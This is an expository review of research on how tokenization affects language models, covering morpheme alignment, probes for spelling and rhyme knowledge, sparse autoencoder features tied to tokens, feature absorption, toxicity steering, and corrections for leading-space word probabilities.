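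*Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020) compared the two main ways of building a vocabulary, byte pair encoding (BPE) and Unigram. BPE split *tricycles* into *t+ric+y+cles*, while Unigram produced *tri+cycle+s*. Measured against a dictionary of English morphemes, Unigram's boundaries had a precision of 62.2 percent and a recall of 20.1 percent, compared with 38.6 and 12.9 percent for BPE. Recall was low for both methods because they keep many common words whole.

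Bostrom and Durrett then trained one model with each tokenizer on English Wikipedia, and another pair on Japanese Wikipedia. In English, the Unigram model scored higher than the BPE model by 1.2 points on exact answers to questions, 1.4 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.2 on recognizing names. In Japanese, it answered 53.7 percent of questions exactly, compared with 41.4 percent for BPE. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the two tokenizers could also differ in where they placed the start of a word. BPE's English vocabulary also had about 1,500 more tokens that hardly ever occurred, so better alignment with roots and endings was not Unigram's only advantage.

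Later, larger comparisons gave much less support for designing tokenizers around morphemes than these two early studies did. Both early studies used small models that fill in missing words.

### Does morphology or data explain the gap between languages?

If badly placed boundaries do serious harm, models should perform worst on languages with many morphemes per word. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish string together endings that each carry one grammatical feature. Fusional languages, which in these studies include English, tend to pack several features into one ending. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, analysed 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. Even with equal numbers of training tokens, the models for agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, meaning they predicted text less well.

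To test whether alignment was responsible, Arnett and Bergen built MorphScore, a measure that covers 22 languages. It checks one morpheme boundary per word, usually between the stem and an ending. The tokenizer scores 1 if it cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of any other cuts, and words left whole are excluded. Agglutinative languages averaged 66.3 percent and fusional ones 53.3 percent, the opposite of what the explanation requires. The scores also had no significant relationship with perplexity, although that regression had only 15 data points.

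The number of tokens needed to encode the same text did not predict perplexity either. A measure of how evenly a text uses the vocabulary explained about 3 percent of the variance, while the type of language explained 10 percent.

Arnett and Bergen found a better explanation in how developers measure training data. Some languages need up to five times as many bytes as English to express the same content, so a developer who gives each language the same number of megabytes gives some of them much less content. The Goldfish models, another collection of single-language models, were trained on amounts of text scaled to correct for this. Their average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that the size of the training data, properly measured, accounts for the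 gap.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A difference that misses the usual threshold for statistical significance may still be real. The Goldfish models also had vocabularies of 50,000 entries, compared with 32,000 in the earlier collection, and their developers built the tokenizers from more text. The two collections therefore differed in their tokenizers as well as their data.

*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) also disputes the other steps. MorphScore gives a full score to a tokenizer that splits *gathered* into eight single letters, because one of the seven cuts falls before *ed*. The Turkish word *arabaları* consists of *araba* (car), a plural ending *lar* and a further ending *ı*. MorphScore gives *araba+ları* a 1 and *arabalar+ı* a 0, although each split matches one of the two boundaries.

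When Poelman and colleagues scored every boundary in 13 languages, agglutinative languages did not do consistently better or worse than the others. F1 was 56 for Hungarian and 25 for Finnish, which are both agglutinative, compared with 40 for English and 16 for Portuguese. In Hungarian words with at least three morphemes, the tokenizer split 71 percent of the boundaries after the stem but only 44 percent of those between endings. MorphScore ignores boundaries between endings, which may matter more in a language that relies on long chains of them. Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexity across languages, because it measures uncertainty per token, and a token may cover more text in one language than in another.

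### Alignment in 70 languages

A later version of MorphScore fixes some of these faults. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, measured precision as well as recall, so a tokenizer loses points for unnecessary cuts. If it splits *books* into [boo, k, s], it finds the only true boundary (recall 1), but half its cuts are wrong (precision 0.5). Arnett and colleagues also compared the alignment of five tokenizers with published results on seven tasks, and accounted for each model's size and each language's estimated share of the training data.

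Arnett and colleagues found that alignment between token and morpheme boundaries explained 2.4 percent of the variance in performance when they measured alignment by recall, and 0.5 percent when they used precision. Models did slightly worse on better-aligned languages, but this does not prove that alignment does harm, and Arnett and colleagues caution that the result is not conclusive. Llama 2 had the highest recall of the five tokenizers, 0.56, but a precision of only 0.13, probably because it breaks words in many languages into tiny fragments and hits the true boundaries by accident. Those languages often have little training text too, and rough estimates of each language's share may not fully correct for that. The data also leave out Arabic and Hebrew, which form many words by changing the vowels inside a root, and Chinese and Vietnamese, which have few endings to test.

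An average over whole languages can also hide an effect on rare words, where Hofmann and colleagues found their only benefit. *Preserving Morphemes* (2026), a study of Nepali, supports this. When the models were trained for the same number of steps, tokens that follow Nepali morphemes improved performance on only one practical task, recognizing names that had not appeared in training. Splitting words into smaller pieces without regard to grammar worked equally well for those names, but it produced longer sequences and worse text prediction. It may therefore matter more that the pieces are small and reusable than that they are grammatically correct. The models had only 17 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

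Models that learn where to split text during training don't necessarily split it into morphemes either. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) examined two such designs. One, the H-Net, had an alignment F1 below 0.1 in every language tested. The other's score ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi.

Tokenization and data size overlap as explanations, though the dispute often treats them as rivals. According to *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the performance gap between languages with simple and complex morphology shrinks substantially when researchers correct for sequence length and for each language's share of the vocabulary. The tokenizer determines both. If it needs twice as many tokens for a Turkish text as for its English translation, a billion training tokens hold half as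 much Turkish as English. The evidence against alignment as a general explanation is fairly good, but it doesn't rule out the tokenizer as a cause.

### How a model learns the letters inside a token

A token's number doesn't indicate its spelling, yet models can often spell words and solve puzzles that depend on letters. In *What do tokens know about their characters*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter, and the probes did much better than chance.

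Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, found that the best-known scores from the earlier study covered only the letter *z*. They repeated the test for the whole alphabet and matched the lengths of tokens with and without each letter, because a longer token is more likely to contain any given letter. The probes scored 84.0 percent for GPT-J and 75.5 percent for GPT-2, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

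To find out where this knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano trained a small model, nanoGPT, on altered versions of a large web corpus, once with BPE tokens and once with every word as a single token.

| Training text | Probe accuracy, BPE tokens (%) | Probe accuracy, whole words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Each vocabulary entry replaced by a fixed random string | 53.8 | 50.0 |
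| Every letter replaced at random | 58.2 | 50.0 |

The last row covers text made of random letters, which has no spelling rules, grammar or meaning, so the researchers expected 50 percent. The probe scored exactly that with whole words, but it reached 58.2 percent with BPE.

The extra information comes from the merge rules. If the first rule merges *e* and *s*, as in the four-word corpus, the tokenizer joins those two letters wherever they meet inside a word, so a token that ends in *e* is never followed by one that begins with *s* in the same word. A model that learns which tokens follow each other therefore also learns something about the tokens' first and last letters, even in gibberish. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a simplified tokenizer whose tokens had at most three letters. The probe scored 62.4 percent, but 50.1 percent when they replaced each token with a random one of the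 same length, which removed the patterns left by the merge rules.

Spelling rules provide further clues once a word is in pieces. In another test, the researchers cut ordinary English words into three-letter blocks, so that *enterprise* became *ent+erp+ris+e*. The probe scored 50.1 percent on blocks at the start of a word and 80.3 percent on later blocks, since English spelling limits what can follow a block such as *ent*.

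Other clues do not depend on the tokenizer, as the 61.2 percent accuracy for whole words shows. Many adverbs end in *ly*, and words such as *slip*, *slide* and *slope* share letters and a meaning. When Sato and Sasano removed grammatical endings from the training text, accuracy for whole words fell by 3.0 points, and it fell by 3.9 when they also removed endings such as *ful* and *tion*. It fell by 3.4 to 3.9 points when they kept words with the same pair of letters from appearing in both the probe's training set and its test set.

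Seeing a word split in different ways may also help. Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on text in which they split some words at random. The average score of their letter probe rose from 63.2 to 66.0 when they split 5 percent of the words, but dropped to 62.3 when they split 50 percent.

All these probes used embeddings, so they cannot rule out that later layers recover more of the spelling. The model may also not use the information the probes detect, some of which is a by-product of the merge rules.

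### Rhymes and syllables

Sounds are even further removed from the tokens, because a text-only model has to infer pronunciation from spelling and from what people write about words. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether two words rhyme. They used 200 pairs that rhymed and 200 that didn't, and left out rhymes with the same last three letters, such as *nation* and *station*. The probe received the activation at the last token of the pair.

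They then inserted slashes between the letters, so that *boy* became *b/o/y* and the model had to process each letter separately. The table gives the probe's accuracy 40 percent of the way through each model.

| Model | Normal words (%) | Words with slashes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.3 | 73.4 |
| GPT-2 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 72.4 | 83.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.0 | 84.0 |

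Commas and full stops had much the same effect as the slash, so the effect is not specific to the slash. ByT5-small, a byte-level model with 300 million parameters, scored 80.1 percent on normal words, nearly as high as the much larger Mistral.

The input-layer scores should be interpreted cautiously. At that layer, the activation at the last token contains nothing about the first word, so a probe should not be able to detect a rhyme. With normal words it still scored 72.5 percent for Llama-3.1, so something about the second word alone must have revealed part of the answer, perhaps because some words appeared in several rhyming pairs. With slashes, when the last token is a single letter, the score rose from only 56.3 percent at the input layer to 85.1 percent a fifth of the way through the model. The early layers evidently gathered useful information from the separate letters, though some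 of it may not concern sound.

Liao and Shi also compared token boundaries with syllable boundaries. For a word with n gaps between its letters, they defined the distance between the two as

STAD = (1/n) Σ |bᵢ − cᵢ|,

where bᵢ is 1 if a token boundary falls in gap i and cᵢ is 1 if a syllable boundary does. *Musical* has six gaps. Its syllables are *mu-si-cal* and Llama 3's tokens are *mus+ical*, so they disagree at three gaps and the distance is 0.5.

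A probe that predicted the number of syllables worked better on words with a distance of 0 than on words above 0.25, explaining 94 percent of the variance against 79 percent in Llama-3.1, again at 40 percent depth. But when every token is one syllable, a probe can get the right answer by counting tokens. BERT's results suggest that this happened, because the probe explained 99.9 percent of the variance at the input layer, where BERT has added each token's position but has not yet processed the word. On the harder task of predicting a word's individual sounds, the advantage in Llama-3.1 was much smaller, at 32 percent against 29 percent.

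### What a failed probe means

If a probe cannot detect from a model's activations that *night* rhymes with *kite*, the model may not have learned how the words sound. Or it may have learned how the letters *n-i-g-h-t* sound without linking those sounds to the single token *night*. The slash experiment supports the second explanation in at least some cases, because the probe's accuracy rose while the model and the words stayed the same. A researcher who tested GPT-2 only on words written normally would have underestimated what it can infer.

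Models that can work something out when the letters are visible don't necessarily use that ability in ordinary text. When Liao and Shi simply asked models whether words rhymed, slashes did not reliably improve the answers. They did improve Llama-3.1-8B's ability to judge rhymes, count syllables and transcribe sounds by training it on 1,200 examples that spelled out pronunciations step by step, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The test words were not in the training examples, and the tokenizer was unchanged. Such a small set of examples could hardly have taught the model English pronunciation from scratch, so it probably learned to use knowledge it already had.

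The same reasoning applies to endings. If a probe for the past tense fails on a word that the tokenizer has cut in the wrong place, researchers can re-cut the word at its morphemes and test again. But a failure on the new split would prove little, because the model can process an unfamiliar sequence badly, as it did with *advance+d*. Researchers need to try several segmentations and layers, and compare each result with that of a probe given only part of the input, to catch shortcuts like the one in the rhyme data. If the probe fails in all of them and the model also answers direct questions badly, missing knowledge becomes the more likely explanation. For a rare word, the training text may have contained too few examples.

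## Learned features that follow tokens instead of meanings

A probe can only find a property that researchers chose in advance and labelled in examples, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions, called features, without labels. Researchers then work out what each feature represents from the texts where it is most active. They hope to find concepts such as deception, but many features follow particular tokens instead.

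### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model, usually from a single layer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = φ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder compares x with one direction per feature, and the function φ sets negative or weak results to zero, so most entries of f are zero. The decoder has a second direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. (The terms b_e and b_d are constant offsets.) Training minimizes the loss

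L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, where R is often the sum of the strengths in f and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some SAEs instead keep only a fixed number of features, such as the 100 strongest. The SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B had 65,536 features, about 28 for each number in the activation vector.

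This loss does not measure meaning. Training favours whichever directions reproduce the activations with the lowest loss, and the SAE receives those activations one token position at a time.

### Features for single tokens

The current token accounts for much of the activation at its position, even in deep layers. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) compared activations from 38,000 prompts with the activations that single tokens produce without context. The prompt's last token was often among the closest matches. Common tokens also dominate the training text, where some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. An SAE can therefore lower its average error more by accurately reproducing the activations for *the* than by capturing an unusual line of thought. As expected, Dooms and Wilhelm found smaller errors for more frequent tokens.

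They then examined a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. For 76 percent of its features, a single token was enough to activate the feature. A minority of features did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

The 76 percent figure probably overstates how many features are tied to one token. A feature for royalty could well be active only on *king* and would still be counted. SAE size also matters. In a series of SAEs for the same layer, features in the larger ones responded to fewer different tokens, and many represented specific tokens.

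Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is a lookup table with one vector for each token t in the vocabulary, which the decoder adds to its output:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d + W_lookup(t)

Each vector in the table starts as the activation that the model produces for its token without context. The table then supplies what is typical of the token, so the features can describe what the context adds. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5 percent of features were active on any single token. These SAEs matched the accuracy of ordinary SAEs with about 25 percent fewer active features.

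The researchers checked whether the new features were also more meaningful by scoring 20 features from each SAE by hand, without knowing which SAE they came from. They used a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another, though these samples are small. The public SAE scored 2.5 even though single tokens could activate most of its features, so the share of such features is only a rough guide to an SAE's quality.

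The table helps less with words that span several tokens. The model assembles *northeastern* at its last token, *astern*, but the table's entry for *astern* cannot capture what is typical of the whole word. Dooms and Wilhelm found that features in later layers represent common pairs of tokens, much as features in early layers represent single tokens, and they suggest extending the table to longer sequences.

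### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Researchers often look for high-level features by comparing a model's activations on two sets of texts. To find reasoning features, for example, they pick the features that are more active on texts with step-by-step reasoning than on other texts. Such a feature might detect reasoning, or it might detect words that often accompany it, such as *wait* and *therefore*. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, designed a test to distinguish these two possibilities.

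The researchers sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, and kept the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two sets. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into the ordinary texts. The altered texts still contained no reasoning, so a feature for reasoning should have stayed inactive. They measured the change in activity as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They counted a feature as sensitive to tokens if d was at least 0.2 and the change was statistically significant.

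Across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features were sensitive to the inserted tokens, and 23 to 66 percent showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8). Results were weaker in two older Gemma 2 models, where as few as 43 percent of features were sensitive and at most 8 percent showed a large effect. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting tokens and used the strongest response for each feature. This makes small effects easier to find by chance, so the large effects are better evidence.

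They also measured how concentrated each feature's activity was, without inserting anything. In 30 to 78 percent of the top features, depending on the combination, more than half of the activity fell on 30 tokens. This suggests that those features may follow tokens instead of meanings, but a feature that does track a topic, such as geometry, might also be active mainly on a few dozen words.

Ma and colleagues further tested 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. For each feature, they had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write ordinary texts that would activate it and paraphrases of reasoning texts that would not. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is demanding, because a feature could respond correctly to most texts and still fail on a few written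 to make it fail. The result counts against treating any of these features as a reliable detector of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that it does not rule out that the features carry some information about reasoning, or that this information is spread over many features.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs tend to capture cue words. In their model, a reasoning text adds a fixed cue to the activation, such as the direction for *wait*, and a part that varies with how the reasoning is phrased. The cue lies along one direction, while the variable part is spread over many. If the SAE's directions are at right angles to each other and R is the sum of the strengths, the best code reduces each strength by λ/2 and sets any smaller strength to zero.

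Suppose the cue has a strength of 1, and the variable part has a total strength of about 1 spread over 100 directions, at roughly 0.1 each. With λ = 0.4, the SAE reduces the cue to 0.8. It keeps a direction in the variable part only if its strength exceeds 0.2, which is true of about one in twenty. The code retains 64 percent of the cue's squared length but only about 1 percent of the variable part's. The calculation assumes that the SAE has learned all the right directions, so the loss comes entirely from the penalty for using them.

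### One code for a whole passage

If the problem comes from reconstructing one position at a time, training on larger units should help. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B activations from chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Its Mean-Chunk SAE averages the activations over a chunk and reconstructs that average. Its Cross-Chunk SAE uses one chunk's average to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk in the same document. The two chunks are likely to share a subject but not the exact words, so this training favours features that represent the subject. The paper compares both SAEs with two token-level SAEs that have the same number of features and were trained on the same billion tokens, so differences in training text cannot explain the results.

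A language model classified 1,000 random features from each SAE, using ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern. Mean-Chunk had 34.8 percent high-level features, compared with 17.2 percent for BatchTopK, a standard token-level SAE. Cross-Chunk was the best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the better token-level SAE.

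The largest difference was in detecting backtracking, where a text abandons one plan and tries another. Wang and colleagues chose one backtracking feature from each SAE and tested it on passages that a language model had rewritten to avoid words such as *wait*. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66 percent of the rewritten passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5 percent. The test was especially hard for the token-level features because the rewriting removed the words that had activated them. One of the token-level SAEs did best on the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning.

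Chunk-level SAEs also lose detail because they produce one code for a whole passage, so a researcher cannot tell which word activated a feature. A concept that occurs in only one word contributes little to the average, as with averaged probes. About two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still failed the test for high-level concepts.

### Features that respond across wordings and languages

Defenders of SAEs can reply that many features do follow meaning, even if they are a minority. If 17.2 percent of BatchTopK's 65,536 features are high-level, that is about 11,000. A feature for a single word can also respond to different tokenizations of that word. One feature in a Gemma SAE is active on both *short* and *SHORT*, which the tokenizer encodes differently.

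*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. This shows that an SAE trained on single positions can learn a feature that doesn't depend on particular tokens. But one well-chosen example can't establish how common such features are, or whether a feature selected with English words will respond to other languages.

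How closely features follow particular tokens also depends on the layer. Ma and colleagues measured this in every layer of Gemma-3-4B and found that feature activity was spread over more tokens in the middle layers than in early or late ones. They saw similar trends in other models. A survey of early layers would therefore exaggerate the problem. Partly for this reason, they ran their own tests on middle and later layers, and most of the supposed reasoning features still responded to inserted tokens.

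### Feature absorption

A feature that responds to many words can still have unexpected gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such gaps in features that indicate a token's first letter, which they studied because the right answer is always known. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most tokens that start with S (F1 of 0.81). It was inactive on *short*, even though the model could spell the word and a probe could detect its first letter.

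On *short*, a feature for that word was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the general feature's direction did. But it was about five times as strong on this token, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. The researchers switched off features one at a time and measured how much this lowered the model's score for the letter S. The feature for *short* had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The word's feature had taken over the general feature's role, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

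The penalty for using features explains why this happens. Suppose the activation for *short* is the sum of two directions at right angles, "starts with S" and "the word *short*", each with a length of 1. Two separate features reconstruct it with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One feature along their sum reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. If the SAE instead limits the number of active features, the combined feature uses one place rather than two. Jin and colleagues prove that both kinds of SAE favour the combined feature when the reconstruction is equally good.

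Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE learned a version of the common feature that was inactive whenever the rarer one was present.

They also defined a rate for measuring absorption in real models:

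absorption rate = tokens with absorption / tokens whose first letter the probe detects

A token counts as a case of absorption if all the main features for its letter are inactive and a single other feature, which points slightly in the letter's direction, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This test misses cases where the main feature is only weakened or several features share its role. Even so, absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with more features or with fewer features active at a time.

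Tokenization is only part of the cause of absorption, which can occur whenever a specific concept always comes with a general one, as *dog* does with *animal*. But the absorbing features in these experiments were mostly tied to individual tokens, and training favors such features when an SAE processes one position at a time. A comparison in *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why, although the paper uses "absorption" for the reverse case, in which one feature for *fruit* replaces separate features for *apple*, *banana* and *pear*.

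Let k be the number of fruits present in one activation, α the size of what distinguishes each fruit from fruit in general, and λ the price of an active feature. Separate features reconstruct the activation exactly and cost λk. A single fruit feature costs λ, plus an error of α²k. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when k is at least 2 and

λ > α²k / (k − 1).

If only one fruit is present, the loss is λ with the specific feature and λ + α² with the shared one, so training always favors the specific feature if the SAE has room for it. A token position is close to this case because it normally holds one word, though attention also brings in traces of earlier words.

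### Reducing absorption

The standard sparsity penalty treats each token position separately, so it doesn't depend on whether the same feature represents "starts with S" every time. Jin and colleagues add a penalty computed over a whole batch of positions. For each feature, it finds the other feature with the most similar direction and penalizes the pair if both are used to represent the same thing. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained with this penalty had less absorption than the same kind of SAE without it, and less than OrtSAE, an earlier method that pushes similar directions apart. Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller sets of features nested inside the full set, had even less absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may also suppress distinct concepts whose directions are similar.

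Most of these measurements still use first letters, including those in *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges features in a hierarchy. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. The original first-letter test covers only words that are single tokens. A method that does well on it may do less well on a concept such as deception, which has no simple list of correct answers.

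### Choosing features from a list of offensive words

Gaps of this kind could matter when developers use SAE features to control a model. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tried to make GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B produce less toxic text. They fed each model a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and recorded which features were active. One method selected the five most strongly active features, and another selected the ten that were active on the most tokens. They then discarded irrelevant features by hand, leaving three to eight per layer.

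Researchers steered GPT-2 and Gemma away from toxic text by subtracting a feature's direction from the residual stream. They tested this on 1,199 difficult prompts and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. At high strengths, steering reduced toxicity more than the five other methods tested, including fine-tuning and prompting. Gemma's text remained about as fluent as before, but GPT-2's became almost entirely incoherent. The reduction in toxicity on these prompts shows that the features were useful beyond the word list used to choose them. Features that were active on many of the listed tokens also worked better than those with the strongest activity, as one would expect if some of the strongest features were tied to single words.

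Steering Gemma with the best feature from a 65,000-feature SAE left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with one from a 16,000-feature SAE. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. When they steered with the sum of all the toxic features they had found in the larger SAE, the difference fell to 0.01. A developer who relies on a single feature may therefore cover only part of a concept.

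A missed word matters more when steering is conditional. In constant steering, the researchers subtracted the direction at every position, whatever the text contained. In conditional steering, they subtracted it only if a toxic feature exceeded a threshold, either at that token or somewhere in the input. Conditional steering interferes less with harmless text, but it has no effect if an insult in an unusual spelling leaves every chosen feature below the threshold. Absorption could cause the same failure for an ordinary insult that has its own feature.

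Goyal and colleagues' main experiments did not test split, respelled or translated versions of the listed words. They acknowledge that they studied only English, wrote the profanity prompts by hand, and chose features in a way that may overlook toxicity that depends on context. Ma and Wang and their colleagues came closer by rewording texts while keeping the meaning, but their tests concerned reasoning and changed the words as well as the tokens.

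A direct test would give the model each listed word in its normal tokens, in an unusual split, in a common misspelling and in translation, and record the chosen features' activations at the word's last token. It would also need to check that the model can still interpret the word, for example by asking for a definition. If the model can define a misspelled insult while every toxicity feature stays inactive, the features have a blind spot.

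## Words with and without a leading space

A tokenizer can encode the same word as different tokens depending on whether a space comes before it. OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, which GPT-4 used, encodes the two *to*s in "to be or not to be" differently because only the second has a space in front of it. The model can't tell from the token numbers that both stand for the same word, so it has to learn this from its training text.

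### Up to six tokens for one word

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so the space doesn't need its own token. But words also occur without a space in front, for example at the start of a text or after an opening quotation mark. If both forms are frequent, both get an entry in the vocabulary. With capitalization, a single word can take up six entries: *word*, *Word* and *WORD*, each with and without a leading space.

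Land and Meister (2026) counted these forms in cl100k. It stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words as single tokens, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them in all six forms. Together, these words take up about 15,900 vocabulary entries. The tokenizer splits the missing forms into several tokens, so a capital letter or a missing space can also change the number of tokens. For example, *together* is one token after a space, but two without one, [to, gether]. The same kind of mismatch affects 5,178 words in cl100k.

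The forms of a word with and without a leading space have separate embeddings, and the model learns each embedding only from that form's occurrences. The rarer form of a common word can therefore get as little training as a rare word. Later layers can still represent different forms of a word similarly. The SAE feature that is active on both *short* and *SHORT* suggests this.

### Marking the edges of words

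Land and Meister also tested a way to remove the duplicates. Their tokenizer puts a marker on both sides of every word and drops the single space between two marked words. With a vertical bar as the marker, *the cat* becomes |the||cat|. To decode the text, the tokenizer turns each pair of adjacent markers into a space and deletes the remaining markers. The word *the* is written |the| whether it follows a space or a quotation mark, so it needs only one entry. One version adds a code for an initial capital and another for all capitals, so *ash*, *Ash* and *ASH* can share an entry.

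The researchers trained BPE tokenizers with about 34,700 entries each, then used them to train language models with 298 million parameters. They measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better and does not depend on how much text each token covers. The last column of the table gives the change for the version that marks words, punctuation and numbers, and also uses the codes for capitals.

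| Language | Entries duplicated by a space (%) | Entries duplicated by capitals (%) | Bits per byte, ordinary tokenizer | Change with markers and codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.3 | 37.4 | 0.8853 | −0.0060 |
| Russian | 19.3 | 17.4 | 0.5503 | −0.0081 |
| Korean | 38.8 | 3.5 | 0.8543 | +0.0003 |

(Both members of a pair count as duplicated, and an entry can appear in both columns.)

The markers removed all the duplicates caused by spaces, but the codes left most of those caused by capitals. Prediction improved by 0.7 percent in English and 1.5 percent in Russian, which are small gains but statistically significant over three training runs. Texts needed hardly more or fewer tokens than before. When Land and Meister marked only words, each English token covered about 9 percent less text, so the model was trained on less text, yet it predicted English better than any of the other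 BPE versions.

Korean had the most duplicates caused by spaces but gained nothing from removing them, so duplication alone can't explain the results. The markers also indicate where words begin and end, and Land and Meister acknowledge that their experiments do not separate this effect from the effect of removing duplicates.

### The probability of a word

Psycholinguists use language models to estimate how predictable each word in a sentence is, and interpretability researchers compare the probabilities of words in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. To get a word's probability, both groups usually multiply the probabilities of its tokens. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) showed that this gives wrong results when tokens begin with a space.

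Suppose that a tokenizer splits *carpet* into " car" and "pet", and that after *She bought a* a model gives " car" a probability of 0.04. This figure covers every word that starts with the token, including *carpet*. The word is *car* only if the next token begins a new word. If the probability of that is 0.9, the probability of *car* is

0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036.

If the remaining 0.1 goes to "pet", *carpet* has a probability of 0.004. Without the correction, *car* and *carpet* add up to 0.044, although the model gave their shared first token only 0.04. Oh and Schuler proved that, for the same reason, the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than one. (If *carpet* had its own token, " car" would not include it.)

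The full correction also takes into account that the previous word might not have ended:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word begins after it) / P(a new word begins before it).

In the example, the last term is the probability that *a* is a complete word. If it is 1, the result is 0.036, and if it is 0.98, the result is about 0.037. Pimentel and Meister independently derived the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024). They add that researchers must decide whether punctuation also ends a word, and that the first word of a text needs a different formula because it usually has no leading space.

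The uncorrected method can also rank two words in the wrong order. GPT-2 splits *matron* into " mat" and "ron", and the method multiplies their probabilities. The product can never exceed the probability of " mat" alone, so *mat* always looks at least as likely as *matron*, even in *I was a matron in France*. After *I was a mat*, the model gives "ron" a high probability and " in" a low one, so *in* looks surprising even though *mat* is the odd word.

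Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, is a common predictor of how long people take to read the word. For *car*, the correction adds only 0.15 bits of surprisal. The correction is larger where the model predicts a comma instead of a space. If the space has a probability of 0.1, the correction moves 3.3 bits from the next word to the current one.

Oh and Schuler tested this on sentences in which a missing comma misleads the reader until a later word reveals the structure. With the correction, GPT-2's surprisal predicted less of a slowdown on the two words after that point. Earlier studies had found that language models underestimate how much such sentences slow readers down, and the correction made the underestimate larger.

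Oh and Schuler found that corrected surprisal predicted ordinary reading times worse than uncorrected surprisal did, while Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved predictions on the same two collections. Oh and Schuler suspect the results differ because of the other variables in each analysis. Pimentel and Meister also repeated two earlier studies and reached the same conclusions as those studies.

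The correction is still in use, for example in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026). But *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) cites an argument that no single rule for assigning spaces is right for every experiment. In self-paced reading, people press a key to reveal each word, so they know the current word has ended, and counting the following space as part of the word suits that design.

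### Prompts that end in a space

A prompt that ends in a space causes a related problem, as when GPT-2 is given the proverb about the one-eyed man with a space at the end. The model's training data almost never had a separate space token followed by an ordinary word, so the model learned to predict something else there, such as a second space.

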